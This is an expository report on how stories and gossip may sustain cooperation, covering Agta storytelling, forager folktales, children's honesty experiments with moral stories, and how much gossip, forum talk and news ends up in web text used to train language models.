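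Missionaries could have affected both storytelling and sharing by encouraging generosity, bringing new stories or discouraging old ones. This could either create a link between the two or hide one. Few Agta regularly attend church, but some camps have had much more contact with born-again Christian missionaries than others. The regression does not adjust separately for this contact, and with only 18 camps, even a few camps with a lot of contact could affect the result.

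Familiarity alone probably does not explain the result, which held when Smith and colleagues accounted for how often people interacted in the 11 camps where they had such data. They describe their evidence as largely correlational and suggest two better tests. Researchers could follow camps over time to see whether people share more after a good storyteller arrives and less after one leaves. They could also tell some people a cooperative story before a game and compare them with people who had not heard it.

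### Knowing that everyone else knows

The theory behind the Agta study is about coordination. As Smith explains in ProSocial World's *Solving Friction with Fiction* (2017), cooperation can fail even when nobody would gain by free-riding. He imagines two people in a boat with one oar each. If only one of them rows, the boat goes round in circles.

Suppose that two people in a boat each gain 2 if both row, after subtracting the effort, and that someone who rows alone loses 1. If p is the chance that the other person will row, rowing gains a person 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, while sitting still gains 0. She therefore does better by rowing only if p is greater than 1/3. She might know how to row and still sit still because she doubts that the other person knows how. If both have heard the same story about rowing, and each saw the other listening, p goes up.

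The rice game is a different kind of problem, which Smith and colleagues call a social dilemma, like the public goods game. A player who gives away a token gives up a meal, whatever the other players do, so keeping it leaves the player better off for any value of p. Since the choices were secret, generosity could not improve anyone's reputation either. The link between storytelling and sharing is therefore not direct evidence that stories solve coordination problems.

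Stories might still affect sharing in this way if many people are like Odi, who is willing to share as long as the others do. Such a person would give away more rice if the stories had convinced him that his camp-mates were doing the same. Or good storytellers may simply persuade people that sharing is right, in which case it would not matter whether anyone knew what the others had heard. A researcher could separate these explanations by telling a story to everyone together in some camps and to one person at a time in others. If common knowledge matters, people who listened together should share more afterwards than people who listened alone.

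### Why anyone would become a good storyteller

If stories make people more cooperative, everyone in a camp benefits, including those who never tell one. Storytelling takes time and practice, so it has the same free-rider problem as punishment. Smith and colleagues looked for benefits to the storytellers themselves.

The researchers asked 291 adults to name up to five people they would most like to live with. They classed people as skilled storytellers if they had received more nominations for storytelling than their camp's average, as 125 of 324 had. After adjusting for kinship, age, sex and other reputations, the odds of being chosen were 1.95 times as high for skilled storytellers as for others. If an unskilled storyteller had a 12% chance of being on a camp-mate's list, a similar but skilled one would have about a 21% chance. The odds ratio was 1.5 for a good reputation in fishing and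 1.27 for hunting, though the hunting result could easily be due to chance. Being a parent, child or sibling of the person choosing had an odds ratio of about 2, similar to that for being a skilled storyteller.

Skilled storytellers also received more rice in the game and had 0.53 more living children on average than others of the same age and sex (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.96). The researchers suggest that people reward storytellers because storytelling benefits the whole camp.

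The paper presents the preference for storytellers as a prediction of this theory. According to The Atlantic, however, Migliano had originally wanted to know which qualities the Agta valued in camp-mates, and her team asked about storytelling almost as an afterthought. They expected it to matter less than the other skills, and the result puzzled them. They then looked at the stories and noticed how many were about cooperation. If that account is right, the preference prompted the theory, so it can't be an independent test of it.

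People may have other reasons to want storytellers around. Lisa Zunshine, a professor of English, has said that creative people tend to have other personality traits that may make them more attractive as partners. The Agta might also have named people they liked, or the best-known people in camp, as good storytellers. Migliano answered that they would then have named the same people as the best hunters and gatherers, and they did not. So the Agta were not choosing on popularity alone, but a person who is good company is more likely to seem a good storyteller than a good fisherman.

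The result about children also has more than one possible explanation. People with several children have more reason to practise telling stories. Grown-up children might also nominate their parents, though skilled storytellers were no more closely related to their camp-mates than other people were.

### How many stories show a penalty?

Four stories from three elders might not be typical, so Smith and colleagues also collected 89 stories from seven hunter-gatherer societies. They classified about 70% of these stories as social, meaning they set out how people should behave towards each other. The next most common category, natural phenomena, covered 39%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a story could belong to several categories.

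The 70% figure is uncertain because of how the stories were chosen. Anthropologists record the stories that interest them, and the researchers searched published sources specifically for stories about social norms to compare with the Agta ones. They say the count covers all the stories they collected, including ones with no social content, but the search may still have raised the proportion. Where a source gave several versions of a story, they used only the longest or most elaborate. They accept that other people might classify some stories differently, but point out that social content was nearly twice as common as any other kind, so small changes in classification would not alter the ranking.

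The main difficulty in learning what gets punished is that the social category is so broad. It includes cooperation, sex roles, dealings with outsiders, norm-breaking and punishment. About 62 stories fall into it, but that total doesn't show how many end in punishment. Smith writes in ProSocial World that the stories either reward people who follow norms or punish people who break them, but that statement doesn't give the number of each.

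One of his examples closely resembles the case of Tano's haunch. In a story from the Andaman Islands, a dove called Ta Mita and a small bird called Ta Koio kill many pigs together. While Mita is away looking for cane to tie them up, Koio hides all the pigs in a tall tree. Mita and his children have to fish for food. As they pass under the tree, burning resin from Koio's cooking fire falls on them, and they realise where the pigs went. Mita plants sharp stakes around the tree, makes it sink into the ground and throws water in the sleeping Koio's ear. Koio jumps up in fright, lands on the stakes and dies.

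The story includes the offence, the discovery and the penalty, some of which Besa might leave out when talking to someone who knew Tano. But the Ju/'hoansi usually complained to hoarders and seldom drove anyone out. If Andaman Islanders treated hoarders even roughly the same way, a listener who took the story's penalty literally would badly misunderstand everyday life there.

In other stories the offender gets away. Schniter, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *Information transmission and the oral tradition*, discuss a traditional story of the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as hunt and gather. The hero, Dojity, steals another man's wife, and people want to kill him for it. He disguises himself in rags, turns his pursuers into porcupines, trees and canes for making arrows, and continues upriver. After the woman gives birth, he turns her into salt. Schniter and colleagues consider the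 story useful for teaching children how to behave, because it includes both a violation and people's angry response to it. A child could learn from it that stealing a wife makes people furious, but also that a thief can escape while his pursuers suffer.

People also use stories to enforce norms that have nothing to do with equality. Smith and colleagues contrast hunter-gatherer stories with those of Bantu farmers in southern Africa, most of which support the authority of leaders. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy told The Atlantic about Maya-speaking people in southern Mexico whose tales of a deadly winged demon restricted where women could go and what they could do. These tales include a clear penalty for breaking a norm that few people would call cooperative.

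### Social rules or animal behaviour

Some researchers think that hunter-gatherer stories are at least as much about the natural world as about social rules. People who live by foraging need to know a great deal about plants, animals, weather and routes, and can't learn it all from experience. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* (Scalise Sugiyama, 2017) gives many examples of stories that contain such knowledge, including two that describe animal behavior a hunter could use. In a story told by the Koyukon of Alaska, a short-eared owl drops a basket of fish and has to dive for it repeatedly, which is how these owls fly. In a Kalapuya story from Oregon, a squirrel tells a deer that it always runs away without looking back to see what scared it.

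The same story can often be read as being about social life or about the natural world. Scalise Sugiyama discussed an Andamanese tale with The Atlantic in which a monitor lizard gets stuck in a tree while hunting pigs. A civet cat helps him down, and they marry. The story could be about cooperation between the sexes, but listeners can also learn from it which animals live in the same places. In the 89-story count, which allowed for such overlaps, social content was more common than natural content. But a story's most common theme isn't necessarily why people tell it or what listeners need from it.

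A researcher's findings can also depend on which stories she hears. Wiessner mostly heard fireside stories about the adventures of real people, and folktales were already in decline when she took her notes in 1974. Scalise Sugiyama quotes another anthropologist, Megan Biesele, who found that Ju/'hoansi tales dealt with uncontrollable weather, scarce game and dangerous animals, as well as relations with in-laws. These subjects overlapped with those of the stories Wiessner heard, some of which were about hunts, bush fires and being chased by animals.

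The two views differ on how much accuracy matters. If a story mainly serves to let everyone know that everyone else has heard the rule, changing the animals does little harm as long as the whole camp hears the same version. If people depend on the story to find water, mistakes can be fatal. In *Cross-cultural forager myth transmission rules* (2023), Scalise Sugiyama and Reilly searched descriptions of forager societies for rules about telling myths. They found such rules in many cultures and concluded that they had features that would help prevent copying errors.

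One predicted feature was a requirement that several people from several generations be present. Listeners who know the story can then correct the teller. But the common-knowledge account also requires a large audience, so this rule fits both theories.

### Stories as lessons

Anthropologists have often reported that hunter-gatherers do very little teaching. Scalise Sugiyama thinks they were looking for something too similar to a Western classroom. She argues that people are teaching if they signal that they are sharing knowledge, make clear whom it is for, and pass on something useful in other situations. Adults do this with babies by exaggerating their voices and gestures, and storytellers do much the same with an audience.

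Her examples come from many societies. Zuñi storytellers in New Mexico paused for 0.4 to 3 seconds. A Crow audience had to say yes after every sentence or two, and if nobody answered, the storyteller stopped, assuming they had fallen asleep. A Gitksan grandmother in Canada would pretend to have forgotten the name of a place so that the children had to supply it. Among the Nehalem Tillamook of Oregon, children at special sessions repeated each sentence until they could tell the story word for word.

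A dramatic voice and a well-timed pause are weak evidence of teaching, since people also use them just to entertain. The grandmother's test, the Tillamook sessions and people's own accounts are much stronger evidence. A Jicarilla Apache man said that adults told children these stories would show them what to believe, and the Tagish elder Angela Sidney, quoted on the blog Talking Stories, said "They used to teach us with stories." Tsimane storytelling, by contrast, does not usually involve direct instruction or correction, according to Schniter and colleagues. Tsimane mostly learn traditional stories from older relatives of their own sex, especially grandparents. Only 5% of adults under 30 tell stories, compared with 44% of those aged 60 or over.

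Some of these lessons were about penalties. If a Jicarilla boy played with his older sister, which the Jicarilla considered improper, someone would tell him a few pointed stories about the mishaps that followed such behaviour. This was a way to warn and rebuke him without mentioning him. Other stories were about tricksters, such as Coyote or Crow, who constantly misbehave. In the Yukon, people taught moderation by telling stories about Crow, who kept getting into trouble because he wanted too much food and sex. Scalise Sugiyama told The Atlantic that the trickster's universality shows that stories about punished rule-breakers are an effective way to make people conform. That universality is good evidence that people everywhere enjoy such stories and think them useful, but it doesn't show whether the stories changed how listeners behaved.

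Storytellers often don't state the lesson directly. Biesele found that Ju/'hoansi tales describe the consequences of people's actions rather than preach, so listeners have to work out the rule from the penalty. Zuñi storytellers never addressed the moral directly to the audience. One character might say it to another, or the teller would convey his view of the characters through how he told the story.

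People who wrote such stories down seldom recorded the storyteller's gestures and tone of voice, and some editors deliberately removed repetitions they found tedious. In the experiments by Shank and colleagues, readers could find a rule in a piece of gossip only if they saw approval or disapproval. A Zuñi child could hear in the storyteller's voice that a character had behaved badly, but someone reading the same words in a book would have to judge from what happens to the character.

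## Folktale collections and experiments with moral stories

Agta camps with better storytellers shared more rice, but data from 18 camps of one people can't show whether stories and cooperation go together elsewhere, or whether stories cause people to behave better. Economists have looked for wider patterns by comparing the tales of about a thousand societies. To test whether stories change behavior, psychologists have read different stories to children and then given them a chance to lie.

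### Punished tricksters and trust

The Russian folklorist Yuri Berezkin compiled a catalogue of motifs in the world's oral traditions. A motif is an image or episode that appears in the tales of several peoples, such as a fox who plays dead to steal fish. The catalogue lists the motifs found in each society's recorded tales. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue used these lists to measure culture in a 2021 study.

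They used human readers and machine learning to classify what happens in the motifs. For trust, they measured how often tricksters like Coyote and Crow suffer for their tricks in a society's tales. They took this as a sign of how little antisocial behaviour people there would tolerate.

Economists have found that societies with more tales in which tricksters are punished are more trusting and more prosperous today. They also found that women tend to have a lower position in societies whose tales show men as dominant and women as submissive, and that people who grew up with tales in which contests usually end badly take fewer risks.

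These patterns appeared in comparisons of ethnic groups, of countries and of the children of immigrants. The comparison of immigrants' children is especially useful because it can hold the country they live in constant. For example, two women might grow up in the same city, one with parents from a society where tricksters in folktales are usually punished and the other with parents from a society where they usually go unpunished. Both women have the same laws, police and schools, so if they differ in how much they trust people, these institutions can't be the whole reason.

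However, immigrant parents pass on more than tales, and a couple who trust their neighbours may raise trusting children without telling them any stories. Trust could also have influenced the tales, if people who seldom got away with cheating preferred stories in which cheats fail. Today's attitudes can't have shaped tales that folklorists wrote down generations ago, but the attitudes of people's great-grandparents could have shaped both those tales and the attitudes people hold today.

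Related societies also tend to share tales. Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, found that the distribution of a number of tales matched the common ancestry of the peoples who told them, but not how far apart those peoples lived. If ten societies inherited both a tale about a punished fox and a habit of trusting strangers from the same ancestors, they provide closer to one piece of evidence than ten for a link between the tale and the trust.

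Trusting others is also different from behaving well. Someone who grew up hearing that cheats always suffer for it might trust strangers because she thinks they fear the consequences. She would have learned about the penalty for cheating, but she might still cheat when she thought nobody was looking.

### Pinocchio, the wolf and the cherry tree

Psychologists have tested whether stories change behaviour by tempting children to break a rule and then to lie about it. Lee, Talwar and colleagues did this with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014). Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed the toys on it from their sounds. The first toys were easy, such as a duck that quacked, but the last came with music that gave no clue. The experimenter said she had left a storybook in her car, told the child not to peek, and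 went out for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children peeked.

When the experimenter came back, she covered the toy, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked. Sixty children heard "Pinocchio", in which a puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. Sixty-two heard "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which a boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a wolf really comes, and the wolf eats him and his sheep. Another 60 heard "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which George admits cutting down his father's tree and his father praises him for telling the truth. The remaining 86 heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which is not about lying.

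Lee and colleagues expected all three moral stories to promote honesty, but only the one about George Washington clearly did. Among children who had peeked, the odds of confessing were 3.13 times as high after that story as after the tortoise story (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92). *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 50% of the Canadian peekers confessed after the George Washington story, compared with about 30% after the tortoise story.

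Next, Lee and colleagues read 60 other children a version with a different ending. In it, George lies about the tree, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him he is very disappointed. These children did not confess significantly more often than those who had heard about the tortoise. The researchers concluded that emphasising the benefits of honesty may be more effective than emphasising the harm that comes from lying.

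But the new ending changed two things at once. George lied instead of confessing, and his father punished him instead of praising him. Children who heard the original may have been influenced by the praise, or they may have copied a boy who confessed. A version in which George confesses and his father says nothing would help separate these explanations. The researchers also compared the altered story only with the tortoise story, not directly with the original.

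The experimenter's instructions could have mattered too, because she told some children to be like George and others not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. George gives a child who has peeked an example to follow, whereas Pinocchio only shows what to avoid.

A penalty described in a story may also have little force once a child has already broken the rule. Suppose a girl expects a scolding if she confesses, with an unpleasantness of 4 units, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the experimenter will catch her if she lies. If a liar who is caught gets the scolding plus an extra penalty L, the expected penalty for lying is 0.1 × (4 + L), so confessing is the better choice only if L is more than 36. But if a story convinces her that she will be praised for confessing instead of scolded, confessing is better whatever L is. Children don't make this calculation, but it shows why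 frightening stories might fail when the listener doesn't expect anyone to find out.

Pinocchio's story should solve this problem, because his nose exposes every lie he tells. In *Deception and attitudes toward deception* (Butean, 2020), 78% of the parents of 59 Romanian preschoolers said they had told their child that lying would make the child's nose grow. If the Canadian children had believed this, those who had peeked should have been much more willing to confess after hearing the story.

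### Repeating the experiment in other countries

Sai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Chinese stories. They tested 108 children aged five and six, all of whom had peeked. Of the 36 children who heard each story, 3 confessed after one about early-morning sword practice, 5 after one about a boy whose father punished him for lying, and 13 after one about a boy whose uncle praised him for confessing. Unlike the Canadian researchers, they compared the last two stories directly, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

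The stories differed in more than their endings, however. The boy who earned praise had admitted to picking flowers, so he was in much the same position as a child who had just peeked. The boy who got into trouble had falsely boasted to his father that he had found an easier way to peel walnuts. To learn from him, a child would have to see that the lesson also applied to hiding a misdeed. The result for the walnut story was also very imprecise, as its effect on the odds of confessing could have been anything from a reduction of about 60% to an eightfold increase.

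Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, tested the American and European stories on 160 Chinese children aged seven to eleven. They found that 79% were honest after the George Washington story, compared with 43% after the tortoise story. The paper gives inconsistent percentages for the wolf story, but its age-group results add up to 30 honest children out of 53, or 57%. In a second experiment, 60% of 50 children were honest after a version in which George's father punishes him for lying. Neither this version nor the wolf story, in which the liar is also punished, differed significantly from the tortoise story.

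Liang and colleagues counted children who had never peeked as honest. Since the children heard the stories only after their chance to peek, some of the differences between groups could have arisen because one group happened to contain more obedient children. The researchers also concluded that the George Washington story did not work on eleven-year-olds. But 7 of the 8 eleven-year-olds who heard the tortoise story were honest anyway, which left almost no room for improvement.

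A Turkish experiment with 176 children aged four and five gave a different result. In *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, Aydin (2024) told the stories before the guessing game, so they could affect both whether children peeked and whether they confessed. "Pinocchio" was the only story that significantly reduced lying compared with no story. The group sizes and test statistics imply that 13 of the 46 children who heard "Pinocchio" lied, as did 28 of the 45 who heard no story. A story about the benefits of honesty had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

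The table shows the percentage of children who told the truth. The Canadian figures and those for the younger Chinese children include only children who had peeked, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Children | When they heard the story | No moral story | Punished liar | Benefits of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, aged 3 to 7 | After the chance to peek | about 30% | no significant difference | about 50% |
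| China, aged 5 and 6 | After the chance to peek | 8% | 14% | 36% |
| China, aged 7 to 11 | After the chance to peek | 43% | 57% (wolf), 60% (altered George Washington) | 79% |
| Turkey, aged 4 and 5 | Before the chance to peek | 38% | 72% (Pinocchio), 56% (wolf) | 50% |

In the Chinese and Turkish experiments, more children told the truth after each story about a punished liar than without a moral story. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the stories may still have a modest effect that groups of 40 or 50 children are too small to detect reliably.

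The Turkish result may mean that a story about punishment works better when children hear it before they break a rule than after. Aydin sorted all the children into truth-tellers and liars without reporting how many had peeked, so some of those who heard "Pinocchio" may have told the truth because they had not peeked. To test this, a researcher could read the same story to some children before they are tempted to peek and to others afterwards, and count peeking and lying separately.

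### When moral stories fail

Moral stories have not made children more honest in every experiment. In *Moral Stories and Young Children's Confession of Misdeeds* (2020), Butean, Buta and colleagues tested Romanian preschoolers. According to Sai and colleagues, neither stories with good consequences nor stories with bad ones led to more confessions. In Singapore, Ding Xiao Pan and her students used stories about animals that behave like people. According to NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025), these stories affected the honesty of children aged three and four but not of those aged five and six. Sai and colleagues attribute the result in older children to the comparison condition, because many of them confessed even without the moral story.

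Children may also need help seeing how a story applies to them. In *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 383 children aged three to six and found that stories about the benefits of honesty promoted honesty only if the experimenter encouraged children to be like the main character. This suggests that the instruction to be like George was important to the Canadian result. But such an instruction can't be necessary everywhere, because Sai and colleagues describe none in their procedure, and the praised-honesty story still worked.

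Another possibility is that children learn less from characters who are unlike them. *Human Characters, Not Animals, Teach Children Best Moral Lessons* (Neuroscience News, 2017) describes research in which stories with human characters did more to promote kind and helpful behaviour than stories with animals. Sai and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the failures, since the unsuccessful experiments used either animals or an imaginary prince. But the younger children in Singapore did respond to animals, so an animal hero does not always prevent a story from working. That matters for traditional tales because many of them, including most of the Agta stories, have animal heroes.

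### What the children already knew

These experiments provide little evidence about whether stories can teach a rule, because most of the children probably already knew that lying was wrong. In Butean's Romanian sample of four- to six-year-olds, 96.6% judged lies to be bad. The Turkish children already knew the stories from home and school, so hearing "Pinocchio" again reminded them of its lesson more than it taught them.

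Stories may still affect how strongly children approve of honesty. Aydin describes a 2016 study by Victoria Talwar and colleagues in which children judged a character's truth-telling more favourably after a story that presented honesty as good than after one that presented lying as bad. According to Sai and colleagues, stories in which honesty is rewarded have also made Canadian children more likely to tell the truth about other people's misdeeds. Such stories could therefore help enforce norms by encouraging offenders to confess and witnesses to report them.

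Children can also understand a penalty in a story and lie anyway. Sai and colleagues checked children's understanding with questions such as why the boy's father had punished him, and excluded the few who had not understood the story. Of the 36 remaining children who heard about his punishment, 31 then denied having peeked. They may not have expected to be punished themselves.

Knowing more about rules and penalties does not necessarily make children more honest. In Butean's sample, children aged five and over were better than four-year-olds at recognising lies and more likely to say that a liar should be punished. Yet Sai and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 35% of three-year-olds lied to hide that they had broken a rule, compared with about 90% of five-year-olds. Lee and colleagues found neither an increase nor a decrease in lying with age.

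Stories might do more to change what people believe about their chances of getting caught. *Stories in Action* points out that adults generally know which acts are illegal but are poor at judging how likely and severe the punishment is. They tend to rely on their own experience or other people's, and a story can supply an example. None of the four experiments in the table measured how likely children thought the experimenter was to find out. If "Pinocchio" deterred the Turkish children, it could have made discovery seem more likely, made lying seem more shameful, or just reminded them of the rule.

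### How long the effect lasts

The children answered the experimenter's question within minutes of hearing the story or, in the Turkish experiment, after a short game. Lee and colleagues and Sai and colleagues both say that researchers still need to find out whether the effect on honesty lasts.

Brazilian soap operas, or telenovelas, provide the best hint that stories can have lasting effects. Of 115 telenovelas that the main network broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% had female characters aged 50 or younger with no children, although in 1970 the typical Brazilian woman had almost six. The network reached different areas at different times, so Eliana La Ferrara and her colleagues could study how birth rates changed as it spread. According to *Stories in Action*, they found that access to the broadcasts reduced fertility by about 7%. Viewers also seem to have paid close attention to the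 characters. About a third of children born in areas with a signal were given a character's name, compared with less than a tenth elsewhere.

Brazilians watched these telenovelas nightly for years, whereas the children in the honesty experiments heard a single story. The telenovelas also showed a different way to live rather than a penalty for breaking a rule. Their effects suggest that repeated stories can change behaviour for a long time, but don't show whether stories about punishment can do the same.

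## How much gossip, forum talk and news is in web training text

Each child in the honesty experiments heard one story, whereas developers train a language model on more stories and conversations than anyone could read in a lifetime. They often don't know how much of that text is about what people did and what happened as a result. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has saved more than 250 billion web pages over 18 years, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). Those pages aren't labeled as gossip or news, so researchers who want to know what a web corpus contains have to classify the pages themselves.

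### Sorting web pages

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) into 24 topics, such as politics, and 24 formats, such as news articles. They first had a large language model pick the most prominent topic and format for each of about 100,000 pages, based on the page's text and web address. Running that model on the whole corpus would have been far too expensive, so they trained small classifiers to imitate its choices. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its choice of topic about 94% of the time and its choice of format about 92% of the time. The large model often couldn't distinguish comment sections from discussion forums, so the researchers merged the two formats.

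The table gives each category's percentage of all tokens, before and after two filters that developers use to pick out high-quality text.

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Format: news articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Format: comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Format: question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
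| Format: creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Topic: entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Topic: politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Topic: social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Topic: crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Every page has both a format and a topic, so a blog post about a divorce probably counts once under blogs and again under social life. The news category excludes editorials and profiles, which fall under nonfiction writing (6.6%), and newspaper interviews, which fall under transcripts (2.5%).

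In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a different classification on a different English corpus. They list 314 billion tokens of discussion and 404 billion of news. Their nine main classes add up to about 2,850 billion, which would make discussion roughly 11% of the total and news roughly 14%, though a page could have several labels or none. Both classifications suggest that about a tenth of web text is people talking to each other on forums and in comments.

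Wettig and colleagues' method assigns each page one format, whichever is most prominent. If a news article about a disgraced mayor has a long comment thread, readers' opinions of the mayor may therefore be counted as news. *propella-1* (2026) describes a newer labelling scheme in which the same page can be both a news report and a conversation.

### From pages to gossip

None of these labels shows whether anyone on a page is talking about a third person, because a comment section may be entirely about graphics cards and a personal blog may be entirely about sourdough. Finding gossip requires examining the text itself.

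Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, randomly sampled 1,500 posts from six busy boards on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board, and used a language model to look for evaluative talk about an absent person. The model found gossip in 35.4% of the posts, or 13.8% excluding gossip about celebrities and politicians.

The share of posts containing gossip varied widely between boards. It was 76.2% on a board for political complaints and 61.0% on one about relationships, but only 13.8% on the stock market board and 13.6% on one called C_Chat. On the basketball board it was 47.9%, or 1.4% with celebrities excluded. All six boards are forums, so Wettig and colleagues' format label would not distinguish them.

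These figures depend on judging which posts are gossip, which is difficult. Two human annotators who labelled some of the same posts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the language model's labels matched theirs to a similar degree. The definition also excludes neutral talk, which made up almost three-quarters of the gossip in Robbins and Karan's recordings.

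As a very rough estimate, gossip would account for about 1.1% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus if it made up 13.6% of the text in comment sections and forums, the rate on the least gossipy PTT board. At the average rate for the six boards, the share would be 2.9%. Both figures assume that English forums resemble Taiwanese ones. Counting the whole of any post that contains gossip makes them too high, while leaving out all the gossip in blogs and celebrity news makes them too low.

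At three-quarters of a word per token, 1.1% of 200 billion tokens is about 1.7 billion words of gossip. Someone who gossiped at 150 words a minute for 52 minutes a day, the average in the recordings, would need about 600 years to say that much. Developers often train models on far larger corpora.

### What quality filters keep

Developers do not train on everything they collect. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.6 trillion tokens. Removing junk with simple rules and then deleting duplicates left 200 billion, which they sorted. They then tried the two quality filters in the table, and each kept about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the sorted text.

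FineWeb-Edu filters web pages by scoring how educational they are. Based on the percentages in the table, it kept about 8% of the text in comment sections and forums and 4% of the text about social life, compared with 58% of the text about science and technology. Encyclopedia-style articles rose from 3.6% of the corpus to 15.2%. A model trained on the result would get fewer accounts of what a particular guest did at a wedding and more general statements about how weddings work. It could still learn rules from those statements, but it would have fewer examples of people breaking them.

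The DCLM filter had nearly the opposite effect on forums. It kept about 22% of the text in comment sections, more than the average for all text, but only 6% or 7% of news articles. The filter selects pages that resemble a set of examples, which, according to *Essential-Web v1.0*, came from a collection of instructions and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It makes sense that a filter trained partly on forum posts would favour forums.

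The choice of filter matters more than the original mix. Comment sections and forums make up 4.4% of the text after one filter and 12.4% after the other, although both were applied to the same pages.

The tests developers use to compare models can also affect the mix of training text. When Wettig and colleagues looked for the best mix of topics for MMLU, a test of mostly academic knowledge, the share of text about social life fell from 4.8% to 0.1%. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it rose to 6.1%. Myntti and colleagues found that small models trained only on news did surprisingly badly on standard tests, while those trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations and badly on science. A developer who chose text by its effect on science scores would probably discard a lot of gossip without meaning to.

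Two published recipes illustrate such choices. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training data of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used web pages that the DCLM filter ranked in the top 10%, and added academic papers, mathematics, code and encyclopedia articles. They took several of these other sources from Dolma, an earlier corpus, but left out its Reddit collection, though some Reddit pages may have been among the web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how developers of the institute's next model sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then adjusted the amounts. They did not sort by format, so the share of forum talk changed only as a side effect of other decisions.

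Myntti and colleagues mention that some developers also discard pages containing blacklisted words. This could remove gossip in particular, because people often express disapproval by swearing. A blacklist that included "asshole" would delete nearly every page of the Reddit forum that provides the best data on everyday moral judgements.

If fifty newspapers print the same agency report about a corrupt official, a developer who deletes duplicates may keep only one copy, but may keep all fifty reports if journalists wrote them separately. People in a camp can judge how much an offence mattered from how often others bring it up, but the number of reports left in a corpus is a poor guide to its importance.

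### Sites that keep crawlers out

Website owners can also refuse to let AI companies copy their pages. Most do so in a file called robots.txt, which lists where crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may not go. Crawlers can ignore this file, and *terms.txt* (2026) cites a case where the company Cloudflare caught the AI search engine Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had refused the crawler it openly identifies as its own.

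The same paper summarises an audit of web corpora between April 2023 and April 2024. Over that year, robots.txt limits on AI crawlers went from covering almost none of the text to covering more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, an older Google web corpus.

News publishers are much stricter about AI crawlers than other site owners. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in the late summer of 2025. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that more than half of reputable news sites fully blocked it. Of the roughly 3,200 reputable sites whose robots.txt files they checked, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in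 September 2023. Only 9.1% of sites known for misinformation did the same.

Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites also blocked Common Crawl's crawler, so new corpora may contain less of their news and relatively more invented scandal. However, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured which crawlers sites allow, not what ended up in any model's training data. Blocking a crawler doesn't erase the copies it already made, and some publishers sell AI companies access to their articles.

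A large forum can disappear from new crawls more suddenly than news can, because one company may control millions of conversations.

### A forum that hands down verdicts

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with abbreviations such as YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"), usually with reasons. The forum had more than 11 million users in October 2023, and Nautilus later reported 24 million members.

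Language models have probably been trained on a lot of the forum's text. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes how researchers tried to disguise posts from the forum by having GPT-4o-mini reword them without the usual phrases. They then asked the model three times whether each post seemed to come from the forum, and it answered yes at least once for all but 7.2% of them. The question was leading, and the situations themselves may be recognisable, but the model was clearly familiar with the forum.

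*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these stories from a six-month period, with 626,714 verdicts. Half the stories had eight verdicts or fewer. In one, the poster told an insurance salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven people who gave a verdict blamed the salesman.

In a sample of the stories, 54.4% of verdicts blamed only the other person and 29.8% blamed only the author. Another 4.8% blamed everyone, 8.9% blamed nobody and 2.1% asked for more information. The author usually comes off better, as you would expect when commenters hear only the author's side. Many posts are also gossip, because the other person is absent and often doesn't know that strangers are discussing them.

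The stories total about 13.5 million tokens without the comments, less than one part in 10,000 of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted. Even a very popular forum could therefore be a tiny part of a model's training text.

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied 369,161 posts and about 11.3 million comments from 2018 to 2021. They read several hundred posts to identify 29 types of dilemma, then had 1,227 people label about 5,000 posts. A language model trained on those labels sorted the rest. The most common settings were family (21% of posts), the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%).

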